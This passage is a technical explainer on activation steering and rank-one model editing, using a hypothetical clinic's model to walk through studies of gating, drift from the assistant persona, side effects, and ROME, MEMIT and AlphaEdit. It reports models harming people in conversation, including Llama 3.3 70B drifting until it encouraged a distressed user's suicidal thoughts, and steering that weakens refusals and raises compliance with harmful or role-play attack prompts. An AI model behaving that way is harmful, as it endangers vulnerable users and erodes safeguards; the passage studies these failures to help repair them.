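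The target rule then moved each of these tokens all the way to the distant target, even the ones closest to the boundary, which the mirror rule moved only slightly. The target rule caused no comparable damage in Qwen, or in Llama when the researchers steered it towards compassion. When they steered Llama away from toxic replies, the target rule's win rate stayed between 0.44 and 0.51. The damage therefore came mainly from the position of Llama's honesty boundary.

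The gate is a probe, so the clinic should check it the same way, by running ordinary messages through the model and measuring the share of tokens that fall below the boundary. This share is the gate's false-alarm rate. The team can lower it by moving the boundary, but the gate will then miss more of the tokens it should catch.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) proposes a second test for the gate. The test compares the prompt's activations with those of the contrasting examples and weakens the steering as the two become less alike, so a prompt unlike any of the examples gets no steering. At the clinic, a message about parking would pass through unchanged, even if its tokens fell below the boundary for frankness.

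### Steering only suspicious prompts

Stickland and colleagues used a simpler gate in 2024. It classified each prompt once and steered the reply only if the prompt looked unsafe. One version used a probe on the activations of layer 20, and another used Llama Guard 2, a separate classifier that roughly doubled the memory needed.

The probe wrongly flagged 20% of the MT-Bench questions, while Llama Guard 2 flagged none. The probe flagged 67% of the attack prompts and Llama Guard 2 flagged 70%, although some of those prompts weren't clearly harmful. With either gate, the model resisted attacks slightly less well than under uniform steering but answered ordinary questions much better. The researchers mainly proposed fine-tuning the model first so that steering would do less damage, but a frozen model can't be fine-tuned.

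A gate on prompts suits faults that the prompt reveals, such as complying with a request for dangerous instructions. It decides before the model has written anything, so it doesn't suit a model that starts a reply well and then becomes too reassuring. A gate on tokens can respond when that change happens.

### Limiting drift from the assistant character

A model can also drift during a long conversation, moving away from the helpful assistant character its developers train it to adopt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how far models move from this character. They had three open-weight models answer the same 240 questions both as themselves and in up to 275 roles, such as a ghost or a consultant. They then subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for the normal assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

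Models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing. They drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. This drift matters more to a clinic than to most others who use these models, because a clinic's patients are often distressed.

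The repair sets a floor τ for the projection along this axis:

*h*′ = *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

If the projection is above the floor, the minimum is 0 and the token doesn't change. If it is below, the token moves up to the floor. With a floor of 3, the token at (2, 1) moves by 1 to (2.6, 1.8), and a token with a projection of 2.9 moves by 0.1. The formula is the same as the mirror rule with a strength of 0.5, so it never pushes a token past the boundary.

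Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of all the projections they had recorded, which was close to the assistant's average. They had to apply it at several layers at once, 8 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama. The floor cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence didn't fall overall. But without the floor, the models gave harmful replies to 65% to 89% of such prompts, so at least a quarter would still have drawn harmful replies with it.

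A floor set on English text may be wrong for other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that the English thresholds for Qwen3-32B did not transfer. If the average reply in some language falls below the English floor, the repair will alter replies in that language even when the model hasn't drifted. A clinic whose patients write in several languages would need to measure the projections in each.

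### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can improve results on average while making them worse on many inputs. Braun and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each set about a different behaviour. For each question, they took the model's score for the answer that showed the behaviour, subtracted its score for the other answer and checked whether steering raised the difference.

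The average rose, but the difference fell for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% for the behaviour easiest to steer to 50% for the hardest, where steering was as likely to lower the difference as to raise it. The share doesn't measure how often steering changed the model's preferred answer, because the difference can fall, for example from 2 to 1.5, without changing that preference. The test covered one older model and no open-ended replies, so the one-third figure may not apply elsewhere.

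Steering worked best on behaviours where the differences within individual pairs agreed closely with the final vector and the two groups barely overlapped along it. A team can measure both before it generates any steered replies.

### Behaviours without a single direction

The pairs may disagree because the behaviour has no single direction. Suppose that for half of the clinic's pairs the frank reply differs from the reassuring one by (2, 1), and for the other half by (−2, 1). The average is (0, 1), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with either difference. This could happen if the model represents frankness about symptoms differently from frankness about medicines, in which case the team could try a separate vector for each subject.

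In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that adding a fixed vector is often too simple a change for the way a model represents a behaviour. Hewitt (2026) gives two examples in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. He trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, and two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. These examples show that doubling a vector's strength won't necessarily double its effect, and that a team using two vectors has to test them together. Hewitt looked for these vectors deliberately, so they don't show how often ordinary vectors behave this way.

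Results can also differ greatly between models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three related methods on up to 36 models. One of them, function vectors, averages the outputs of selected attention heads over worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding this average should let the model do the task without the examples. With the original settings, only 20% of model-task combinations reached 90% of the accuracy that five worked examples gave. Searching for the best settings raised this to 52%. These vectors teach a task instead of shifting a tendency, so the percentages don't apply to honesty or frankness. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a recipe that worked on Llama will work on the clinic's model.

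### Use in live products

No provider appears to have publicly confirmed using steering to repair a fault in a live product. The results on repairing models with steering come from laboratory tests, mostly on open-weight models, so there is no published record of how a steering vector performs over months of real traffic.

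## Unintended effects of steering

Without records from live products, the best evidence about side effects comes from experiments that steer a model towards one behaviour and then measure others.

### Why one vector changes several behaviours

The directions for different behaviours can overlap. Suppose that, in the two-number example, replies get longer as activations move along (1, 0). The frankness direction (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with (1, 0), so moving a token's activations by 2 towards frankness also moves them by 1.2 towards longer replies. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such overlaps arise because a model packs many concepts into fewer dimensions, but its experiments don't test this hypothesis.

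Adding a vector can also change the activation's length. Steering the token from (2, 1) to (3.2, 2.6) increases its length from 2.24 to 4.12. The part perpendicular to frankness, which represents everything else about the token, still has length 1, but it falls from 45% of the total length to 24%. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models all rescale the activation to a standard length before each attention and feed-forward step, so the later layers receive that part at about half its former strength.

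Uniform steering changes the activations at every token, including those in a phone number or a dose. Attention then carries these changes to later tokens, so small disturbances can build up over a long reply.

### What 23 methods gained and lost

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B models. Nineteen of the methods steer activations, two use prompts and two use fine-tuning. The paper's test suite, SteerScope, has 15 measures. One covers the intended effect, 11 cover side effects, and three cover performance in other languages and with less or different training data.

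The task was to include a given concept in replies to ordinary requests. For each of 500 concepts, a language model wrote 72 pairs of example replies, each with one reply that included the concept and one that didn't. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then scored the replies from 0 (no sign of the concept) to 2 (clearly present).

The side-effect measures are fluency, relevance to the request, exact instruction-following, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, truthfulness, compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones and two kinds of social bias. Yang and colleagues expressed each loss as a share of the measure's range:

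loss = (score without steering − score with steering) / range

They reversed the sign where a lower score is better, then averaged the 11 losses with equal weight. A fall in relevance from 1.9 to 1.6 on the 0–2 scale counts as a loss of 0.15.

Every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage. One of the strongest, A-PSR, learns a direction for every layer and a gate that sets the steering strength for each token. It raised the concept score by 1.30 points on the 9B model, with an average loss of 0.12, and by 1.20 points on the 2B model, with an average loss of 0.11.

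An average loss of 0.12 could mean that all 11 measures fell by 12% of their range, or that two fell by 66% and the rest didn't change. The measures often ranked the methods differently, and refusals of harmless requests were only weakly related to the other losses. A team should therefore look at each measure separately.

The comparison with prompting doesn't depend on weighting the measures equally. Yang and colleagues recalculated the average loss with a million random sets of weights, and for over 99.8% of those sets, no other method beat the prompt on both effect and damage. When they concentrated the weight on a few measures, the figure fell to 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model.

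Simple methods, such as adding the difference between two averages to the activation, generally had a worse tradeoff between effect and damage than methods trained to produce the concept. Spherical Steering, which keeps the activation's length fixed by rotating it, didn't solve the problem either. In English tests on the 2B model, it raised the concept score by only 0.08 points and lowered the fluency score by 0.23.

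The researchers also tested each method on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, keeping the strength they had chosen in English. The table gives results for the 2B model in points on the 0–2 scales, with English first and the average of the other four languages second.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
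| One fixed prompt for all concepts | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.45 | 0.02 → 0.00 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |

The intended effect mostly carried over to the other languages, but replies usually lost more relevance in them than in English. This happened with 11 of the 13 methods that worked well enough on the 2B model to compare, although for one of the 11 the difference was only 0.001 points, and with 14 of 15 on the 9B model. If the clinic checked only English replies, it could conclude that its vector was harmless while patients writing in Korean got off-topic answers.

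These figures probably overstate the damage a repair would do. Working a landmark into an answer about tax deliberately takes it off topic, whereas a frank answer can stay on topic. Both models are also small and date from 2024. Most methods steered layer 20 in both models, which is 77% of the way through the smaller one and 48% through the larger, so some methods might have done better at another layer.

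The scoring depends on a language model too. In an earlier check of the same scoring method, five people each rated 30 replies. GPT-4o mini's scores agreed with theirs about as well as the people's scores agreed with each other, but neither agreement was very strong (correlations of 0.58 and 0.57).

### Prompting compared with steering

SteerScope builds on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues that also compares prompting, fine-tuning and steering on 500 concepts. AxBench measures only two side effects, relevance and fluency. It combines them with the concept score in a harmonic mean:

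overall score = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

Here *C* is the score for the concept, *I* for relevance to the instruction and *F* for fluency. If any of them is 0, the overall score is 0. A fluent reply that clearly contains the concept but is only loosely related to the request gets 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5 out of 2. A method can therefore do well on AxBench while often straying from the question, and the score doesn't measure any harm to the model's mathematical ability or its refusals.

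The best steering methods now beat prompting by this measure. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that A-PSR did so on both Gemma 2 models, though relevance dropped noticeably on the smaller one. Because SteerScope counts more kinds of damage, it ranks A-PSR less favourably.

Supporters of gated steering can argue that better examples and a better choice of layer would narrow the gap. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives some evidence for the point about examples. It found that AxBench's recipe, which edits a concept into the model's ordinary reply, is unsuitable for tendencies. The ordinary reply may already be flattering, for example, and then the edited reply barely differs from it. Examples from opposite ends of the scale gave better vectors.

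Gating also helps limit the side effects of steering. In *GAPS* (2026), strong ungated steering sharply lowered Gemma 3 4B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, while gated steering kept the score close to normal across most steering strengths.

A-PSR already has a gate and steers every layer, but it still had an average loss of 0.12. These improvements make steering better than a plain vector but not better than a prompt. SteerScope tested only inserted concepts, so it is still unclear whether better examples would close the gap for a tendency such as frankness.

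One practical advantage of steering is that its strength can be adjusted in small steps. In tests of instruction-following, *Steer Like the LLM* found that combining steering with a prompt consistently worked better than a prompt alone, though some models became less coherent. The clinic should therefore start with a sentence in the system prompt and add a weak steering vector only if that sentence doesn't correct enough replies.

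### Predicting side effects

A team can't test every behaviour, so it would help to know in advance which ones a vector is likely to change. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, studied 67 behaviours, from empathy to checking code for security problems, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They found vectors that reliably changed 47 to 52 of these behaviours, depending on the model.

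For each steering vector, the researchers used up to 96 prompts and generated four replies to each prompt at each of five strengths, for a total of about 128,000 replies per model. A larger model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers then fitted a line to each behaviour's scores to measure how they changed with the vector's strength.

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths. In a small control, random directions moved scores by about 0.007.

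In one pattern, which accounted for about 64% of the variation, many vectors made replies either more elaborate, with extra examples and suggestions, or more terse. A clinic testing a frankness vector should therefore check the length of replies and the number of unrequested suggestions early on.

Some side effects between two traits went only one way, and others changed sign depending on which trait was steered. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. Cosine similarity can't capture this difference, because the similarity of *A* to *B* is the same as that of *B* to *A*. Similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

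Ong and colleagues instead predicted each effect from ordinary, unsteered replies:

predicted effect of steering *i* on behaviour *j* = (*Wv*ᵢ) · *r*ⱼ

The vector *v*ᵢ steers behaviour *i*. The matrix *W* estimates how the change develops over the next few layers, and *r*ⱼ is a probe for behaviour *j* at the later layer. Because the formula uses a steering vector for one behaviour and a probe for the other, swapping the behaviours gives a different prediction.

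The method got the direction right for 68% to 78% of the effects in the tenth it predicted to be largest. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right for 50% to 58%. Plain cosine similarity was right for 66% to 75% of the tenth it predicted to be largest, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. The new method was better than cosine similarity at ranking a vector's effects, and it also works for behaviours that have a probe but no steering vector.

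The top tenth of the method's ranking included only about a fifth of the largest real effects. The method can therefore help researchers choose what to test first, but it can't show that anything is safe to leave untested. The scores are also uncertain. When one of the researchers rated replies for 15 of the behaviours without seeing the model's scores, the two sets of scores met the study's standard for agreement on only four.

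### Changes to refusals and other safety behaviour

Steering with a vector for a harmless trait can weaken a model's refusals. In tests by Siu and colleagues, steering Llama 3.1 8B to stick to the text it was given made it more willing to comply with harmful requests. It also became more biased and worse at moral judgements, even with a gate. A hospital might choose this repair for a model that ignores the hospital's guidelines.

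Teams sometimes check for this risk by measuring how similar their vector is to the refusal direction. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that similarity and the measured change in refusals, so a low similarity doesn't show that a vector is safe. The test kit needs to include requests that the model should refuse, and the team has to run them at the chosen steering strength.

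SteeringSafety covers 18 datasets and three models. Social behaviours, such as flattery and encouraging users to keep talking, were among those that changed most. Steering to reduce invented or contradictory statements shifted one model's political opinions by as much as 28 percentage points to the left and another's by 25 to the right. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points on average, so testing only reasoning would have missed nearly all of these changes.

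Siu and colleagues reduced the damage by rejecting settings that changed ordinary replies too much. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's next-token probabilities without steering (*p*) and with it (*q*):

KL = Σ *p* ln(*p* / *q*)

Siu and colleagues discarded any combination of layer and steering strength whose average KL divergence on ordinary requests was above 0.1. If two tokens each have a probability of 50% and steering changes this to 70% and 30%, the divergence is 0.087. Without this limit, steering often worked better, but the side effects frequently more than doubled. Replacing the limit with a gate usually gave a better balance between effectiveness and side effects. The exception was steering against bias, where the prompts resembled ordinary ones and the gate switched steering on too often.

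Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, tested whether steering still works when its strength is fixed and the wording changes. They set three requirements:

- **Effect:** the average probability of the desired answer must be at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 above its unsteered level. Accuracy must rise by at least 5 percentage points, with little variation between inputs.
- **General ability:** accuracy on unrelated tests may fall by no more than 2 percentage points.
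- **Robustness:** at least 80% of the steered probability must remain in the worst stress test.

One study used multiple-choice questions to test two methods for increasing refusals on four older models. All eight combinations of method and model failed the first requirement. Contrastive activation addition met the second requirement on all four models, while the probe-based method met it on none. Only one combination met the third.

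These failures are partly due to strict thresholds. On Llama 2 7B, for example, contrastive activation addition raised the probability of the desired answer from 0.65 to 0.77, just short of the required increase. The probability fell most, to about 0.5, in a stress test that encoded the questions. That is the same as guessing between two answers, and the models may not have understood the questions, so this result is weak evidence about steering. Milder changes, such as a new role or different answer labels, sometimes weakened the effect and sometimes strengthened it.

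### Errors in measuring what a vector does

Even a large improvement on the target behaviour can be misleading, because random directions may produce part of it. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B keep to the truth instead of agreeing with the user. It compared the vector with 320 random directions, each scaled to give about the same KL divergence as the vector on neutral prompts. On average, the random directions produced 26.5% of the real vector's effect. Matching the vectors' lengths would have been a weaker control, because two vectors of equal length can change the output by very different amounts.

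A second control randomly swaps the good and bad examples within pairs and rebuilds the vector. The swap is supposed to remove the behaviour and preserve everything else, but a quarter of the rebuilt vectors still had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original. Four of the 320 rebuilt vectors beat the original, and all four had a similarity above 0.8. A team using this control should report these similarities, because a close copy of the original vector isn't a fair test of whether its direction matters.

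Luo and colleagues also tested two models on a set of 64 facts, with the user asserting a wrong answer in one version of each question and the right answer in the other. They scored each model under two rules. The vector improved the score in all four combinations of model and rule when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of the four when the user was right. It seemed to make the models disagree more whether or not the user was right. At the clinic, a vector against flattery needs the same test, with some patients who are mistaken about their medicine and others who are correct.

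In written answers, three human raters found a real improvement for one of the two models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It gave the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, with no clear loss when the user was right. Qwen barely changed. An automatic judge scored 0.56 for agreement with the raters, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had required 0.80, so they didn't rely on its verdicts.

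### Measuring a strength curve

A strength curve shows the benefit and damage at each steering strength. The clinic could measure one for its frankness vector as follows:

1. Divide the faulty and sound cases into one set for choosing the strength and another for the final test.
2. Generate several replies to each case in the first set, without steering and at five or more strengths. Run the test kit's controls too, matching the random directions by KL divergence.
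3. Discard strengths that damage the text. Ong and colleagues rejected any at which the unsteered model's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected it finds the text, rose by more than 20%. The KL limit of 0.1 is another option.
4. At each remaining strength, measure the correction rate, the disruption rate, refusals, reply length and the results for near neighbours and each language. Have clinicians check a sample of any automatic scores.
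5. Rule out strengths that break a fixed limit, such as missing one known emergency. Minimum scores for fluency and relevance are useful too. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) found that strict minimums reduced the scores of the strongest methods most.
6. Choose among the rest by comparing the extra faults corrected with the extra sound replies broken.

The last step is easy to get wrong. Suppose 1,000 of the clinic's 10,000 replies are too reassuring, and the curve gives these results:

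| Strength | Faults corrected | Sound replies broken | Extra replies broken per extra fault corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 18 | 0.18 |
| 1.0 | 300 | 90 | 0.36 |
| 1.5 | 400 | 270 | 1.8 |
| 2.0 | 420 | 810 | 27 |

If a fault and a disruption do equal harm, a strength of 1.0 is better than 1.5. At 1.0, steering corrects 300 replies and breaks 90, a net gain of 210. At 1.5, it corrects 400 and breaks 270, a net gain of 130. Going from 1.0 to 1.5 corrects another 100 replies but breaks another 180, so the increase is worthwhile only if a fault does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a disruption.

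When two strengths give similar results, Ding and colleagues prefer one whose neighbouring strengths also do well, because an isolated peak may be due to chance. The clinic should then fix the strength and run the second set of cases once. If it adjusts the strength after seeing those results, it needs new cases for another final test.

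## Changing a stored association with a rank-one edit

A steering vector shifts a tendency across many replies, so it isn't suited to correcting a single fact. Suppose the clinic's model gives 90 mg as the maximum daily dose of a drug when the current limit is 60 mg. Adding the guideline to the prompt is the simplest repair, but it fails if the software doesn't retrieve the right passage. The alternative is to change the dose stored in the weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

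Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) represents a fact as a link between a subject (a drug), a relation (its maximum daily dose) and an object (90 mg). An edit keeps the subject and the relation and replaces the object.

### A matrix as a store of keys and values

Meng and colleagues treat the expanded list of numbers inside a layer's feed-forward network as a key, *k*. The network's second matrix, *W*, turns the key into a value, *Wk*, which the layer adds to the residual stream. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a key has 18,944 numbers and a value has 3,584. On this view, the drug's name produces a key, and the value contains what the layer has stored about the drug.

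The evidence for this view came from an experiment called causal tracing. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual statements it completed correctly. They ran each one normally, then with noise added to the subject's name, and then with the same noise but one internal state restored to its normal value. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. ROME therefore edits a feed-forward matrix in a middle layer and takes its key from the last token of the name.

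For the clinic's drug, an edit would go like this:

1. **Find the key.** The team runs texts that end with the drug's name through the model and records the key at the last token. The words before the name affect the key, so the team averages over several random openings. Without the openings, ROME's overall score in the researchers' tests fell from 89.2 to 86.1 out of 100.
2. **Find the value.** An optimiser searches for a vector *v* that makes the model answer "60 mg" when *v* replaces the layer's normal output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "[drug name] is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats the drug as the same kind of thing. The search takes at most 20 steps and changes no weights.
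3. **Change the matrix.** The team calculates a new matrix, *W*′, that turns *k* into *v*.

An edit to GPT-2 XL took about two seconds on one GPU.

### Solving for the smallest change

Many matrices would turn *k* into *v*. ROME chooses the one that changes the values of ordinary keys least. Let Δ = *W*′ − *W* be the change to the matrix, and let *r* = *v* − *Wk* be the change needed in the value. If *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on are ordinary keys, the problem is to

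minimise Σ |Δ*k*ᵢ|² subject to Δ*k* = *r*.

The solution depends on the ordinary keys only through their second-moment matrix, *C* = Σ *k*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ, which records how strongly they use each direction. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys taken from Wikipedia text. The rest takes three steps:

1. Setting the derivative to zero, with a vector of multipliers λ for the condition, gives Δ*C* = λ*k*ᵀ.
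2. Multiplying both sides by *C*⁻¹ gives Δ = λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ.
3. Putting this into Δ*k* = *r* gives λ = *r* / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*).

The edited matrix is therefore

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*).

The change is the outer product of two vectors, divided by a number, so it has rank one. Meng and colleagues derive the same formula by assuming that *W* is already the best fit to everything it stores, but minimising the change directly doesn't require this assumption.

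As a two-by-two example, let *W* be the identity matrix, which maps every key to itself, and let *C* = diag(4, 1), which means that ordinary keys lie much more along the direction (1, 0) than along (0, 1). The edit should make the matrix map *k* = (1, 1) to *v* = (3, 1).

- *v* − *Wk* = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)
- *C*⁻¹*k* = (0.25, 1)
- *k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k* = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25
- Δ = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0]] / 1.25 = [[0.4, 1.6], [0, 0]]
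- *W*′ = [[1.4, 1.6], [0, 1]]

| Key | Value before | Value after | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited fact | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 2 |
| (1, 0), common | (1, 0) | (1.4, 0) | 0.4 |
| (0, 1), rare | (0, 1) | (1.6, 1) | 1.6 |

The edit moves the rare key by 1.6, four times as far as the common key, which moves by 0.4. Weighted by *C*, the total squared change is 4 × 0.4² + 1 × 1.6² = 3.2. The total would be 5 if the edit ignored *C* and moved both keys by 1, and 4 if it left the common key alone and moved the rare key by 2.

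This protection depends on the text used to estimate *C*. A drug name that appears daily in the clinic's messages may be rare in Wikipedia, so an edit to one drug could greatly change the values of similar drugs. The clinic could reduce this risk by including its own messages in the sample.

### Results on the usual tests

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, such as the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Because the statements are false, a model that repeats one after an edit can't have stored it before the edit.

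In GPT-2 XL, the edit made the new answer more probable than the old one in nearly all of 7,500 cases, and in 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer was the more probable one in 75.4% of prompts, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Fine-tuning one feed-forward matrix on the new fact also succeeded on the original prompts, but it lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

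These results leave several gaps for the clinic. The reworded prompts in CounterFact keep the subject's exact name. A drug's brand name would produce a different key from its generic name, so the team has to test both names and may have to edit each separately. An edit also works in only one direction, so changing the answer to "What is the maximum dose of this drug?" doesn't change the answer to "Which drug has a maximum dose of 90 mg?" Meng and colleagues also didn't study numerical knowledge, which includes doses.

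The edited model may also produce false details that fit the new fact. After the edit about Pierre Curie, GPT-2 XL generated text saying he invented the first vaccine.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that causal tracing doesn't work for choosing which layer to edit. For the drug's dose, this method would mean tracing the fact and editing wherever the effect is strongest. The researchers traced 652 facts in the model GPT-J, edited each one at several layers, and compared the strength of the tracing effect at a layer with the success of the edit there.

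At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

The first of those figures overstates how much the choice of layer mattered. ROME's average score for making the new answer probable was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the last layer probably accounts for most of the variation. The lack of any link with tracing is better supported. It held for other editing methods, another model and another set of facts, and also when the researchers tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it.

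Hase and colleagues hypothesize that information builds up across layers, so an edit in one layer can override what others have contributed. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to. Tracing did help identify the right token, since ROME works better at the last token of the subject's name than elsewhere. To choose a layer, the clinic should make the same edit at several layers and compare the results on its test kit.

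### Making many edits

A hospital that updates its drug guidelines may have hundreds of doses to change. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to this case with a method called MEMIT. It puts the new keys side by side in a matrix *K*₁ and the changes needed in their values in a matrix *R*, then calculates

Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

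*C*₀ is the average second-moment matrix of ordinary keys, multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect old associations. ROME makes the new key produce exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT makes it produce a compromise between the old and new values. If *C*₀ is diag(4, 1) in the two-number example, MEMIT moves the value for (1, 1) to about (2.1, 1), 56% of the way to (3, 1).

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in the case of GPT-J. The first layer supplies a sixth of the change, the second a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last supplies the rest. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited questions. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, the model scored 21.0%, below its score of 26.4% before any editing. MEMIT is still used as a reference method, for example in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct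 Generalization* (2026).

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the compromise with a restriction. It projects the change onto the null space of the keys to be preserved, the set of directions perpendicular to all those keys. A change confined to those directions leaves the preserved values exactly as they were. If (1, 0) were the only preserved key in the example, AlphaEdit would keep that key's value and change *W* to [[1, 2], [0, 1]]. This result ignores a small penalty on the size of the edit.

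In a real model, ordinary keys use nearly every direction at least slightly. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as free if the sampled keys use it very little, which makes the protection approximate. For edits made in several rounds, they add a term that protects earlier edits. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with their method, in batches of 100, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of CounterFact cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME.

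Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed these results in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and tried the method on newer models. It reached 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45% on Gemma 2 2B and 49% on Phi-3. Choosing between the two answers at random would give 50%. They suggest that the method fails on Gemma because Gemma rescales the feed-forward output before adding it to the residual stream, while the search for *v* assumes that the layer adds the output unchanged. The method also became unreliable on every model to which they applied 5,000 edits.

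Even after 2,000 edits, when the scores were high, the models wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't tell whether the edits or a bug in the published software caused this. In either case, the models could score high because the test only compares the probabilities of two answers and doesn't require a usable reply.

### What happens when models answer freely

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested edits under conditions closer to ordinary use. They collected 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets, kept those that a model got wrong, and used six methods to edit in the right answers. Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%. When the edited Llama 2 7B Chat answered the same questions freely, the average success rate was 38.5%.

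That average includes two methods that store edits in added components, which scored only 1.2% and 21.6%. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. The researchers used a version of ROME that corrects an inconsistency in how the original software computed keys.

Much of the difference comes from two features of the usual tests. One is teacher forcing, in which the tester checks the model's prediction for each token of the correct answer, then supplies the correct token before moving to the next. Suppose the right answer is "60 mg daily", with each word as one token, and the edited model still predicts "90" first. The tester marks that token wrong but supplies "60", and the model then correctly predicts "mg" and "daily", so it scores 67% despite getting the dose dangerously wrong. When a model writes freely, its own mistakes stay in the text and can lead to others.

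The other feature is that the test cuts the model's answer to the length of the correct one. If the correct answer is "60 mg daily" and the model writes "60 mg daily, or 90 mg if the pain continues", the test scores only the first three words and gives the model 100%. In one of the study's examples, an edited model correctly wrote "April 1st" and then continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd".

Yang and colleagues used 3,000 questions to measure the effect of each feature on Llama 3 8B. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

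| Change to the test | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| None (the usual test) | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Task instructions added to the prompt | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| A language model judges the answer as a whole | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Answer runs to its natural end | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score by 8 percentage points, and letting the answer run on lowered it by another 23. Some of the extra text only repeated the right answer, and software could trim that repetition. But when the answer is a dose, a wrong sentence after the right one is a serious fault, so the stricter test is the relevant one for the clinic.

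Success rates fell much further when the researchers made 1,000 edits one after another, averaging about 9% over all methods and three models. ROME's was 0.1% on each model, and MEMIT's was 0.2% or less. A separate test, in which MEMIT made 100 edits to Llama 3 8B in five batches of 20, may explain the drop. Later edits undid earlier ones, and each new batch was less effective than the last. On the same model, MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 edits in a single batch, but its success rate was still below 30%.

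The study acknowledges that putting the right answer in the prompt may work better for answering questions, but it didn't test this. So the clinic should try adding reference text to the prompt first and keep edits for a few facts that the model still gets wrong. It should make those edits together, let the model write complete replies, and check every dose in them.

### When an edit and a steering vector are the same

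The ROME formula shows what an edit does to every other input. For any key *x*, the edited matrix gives

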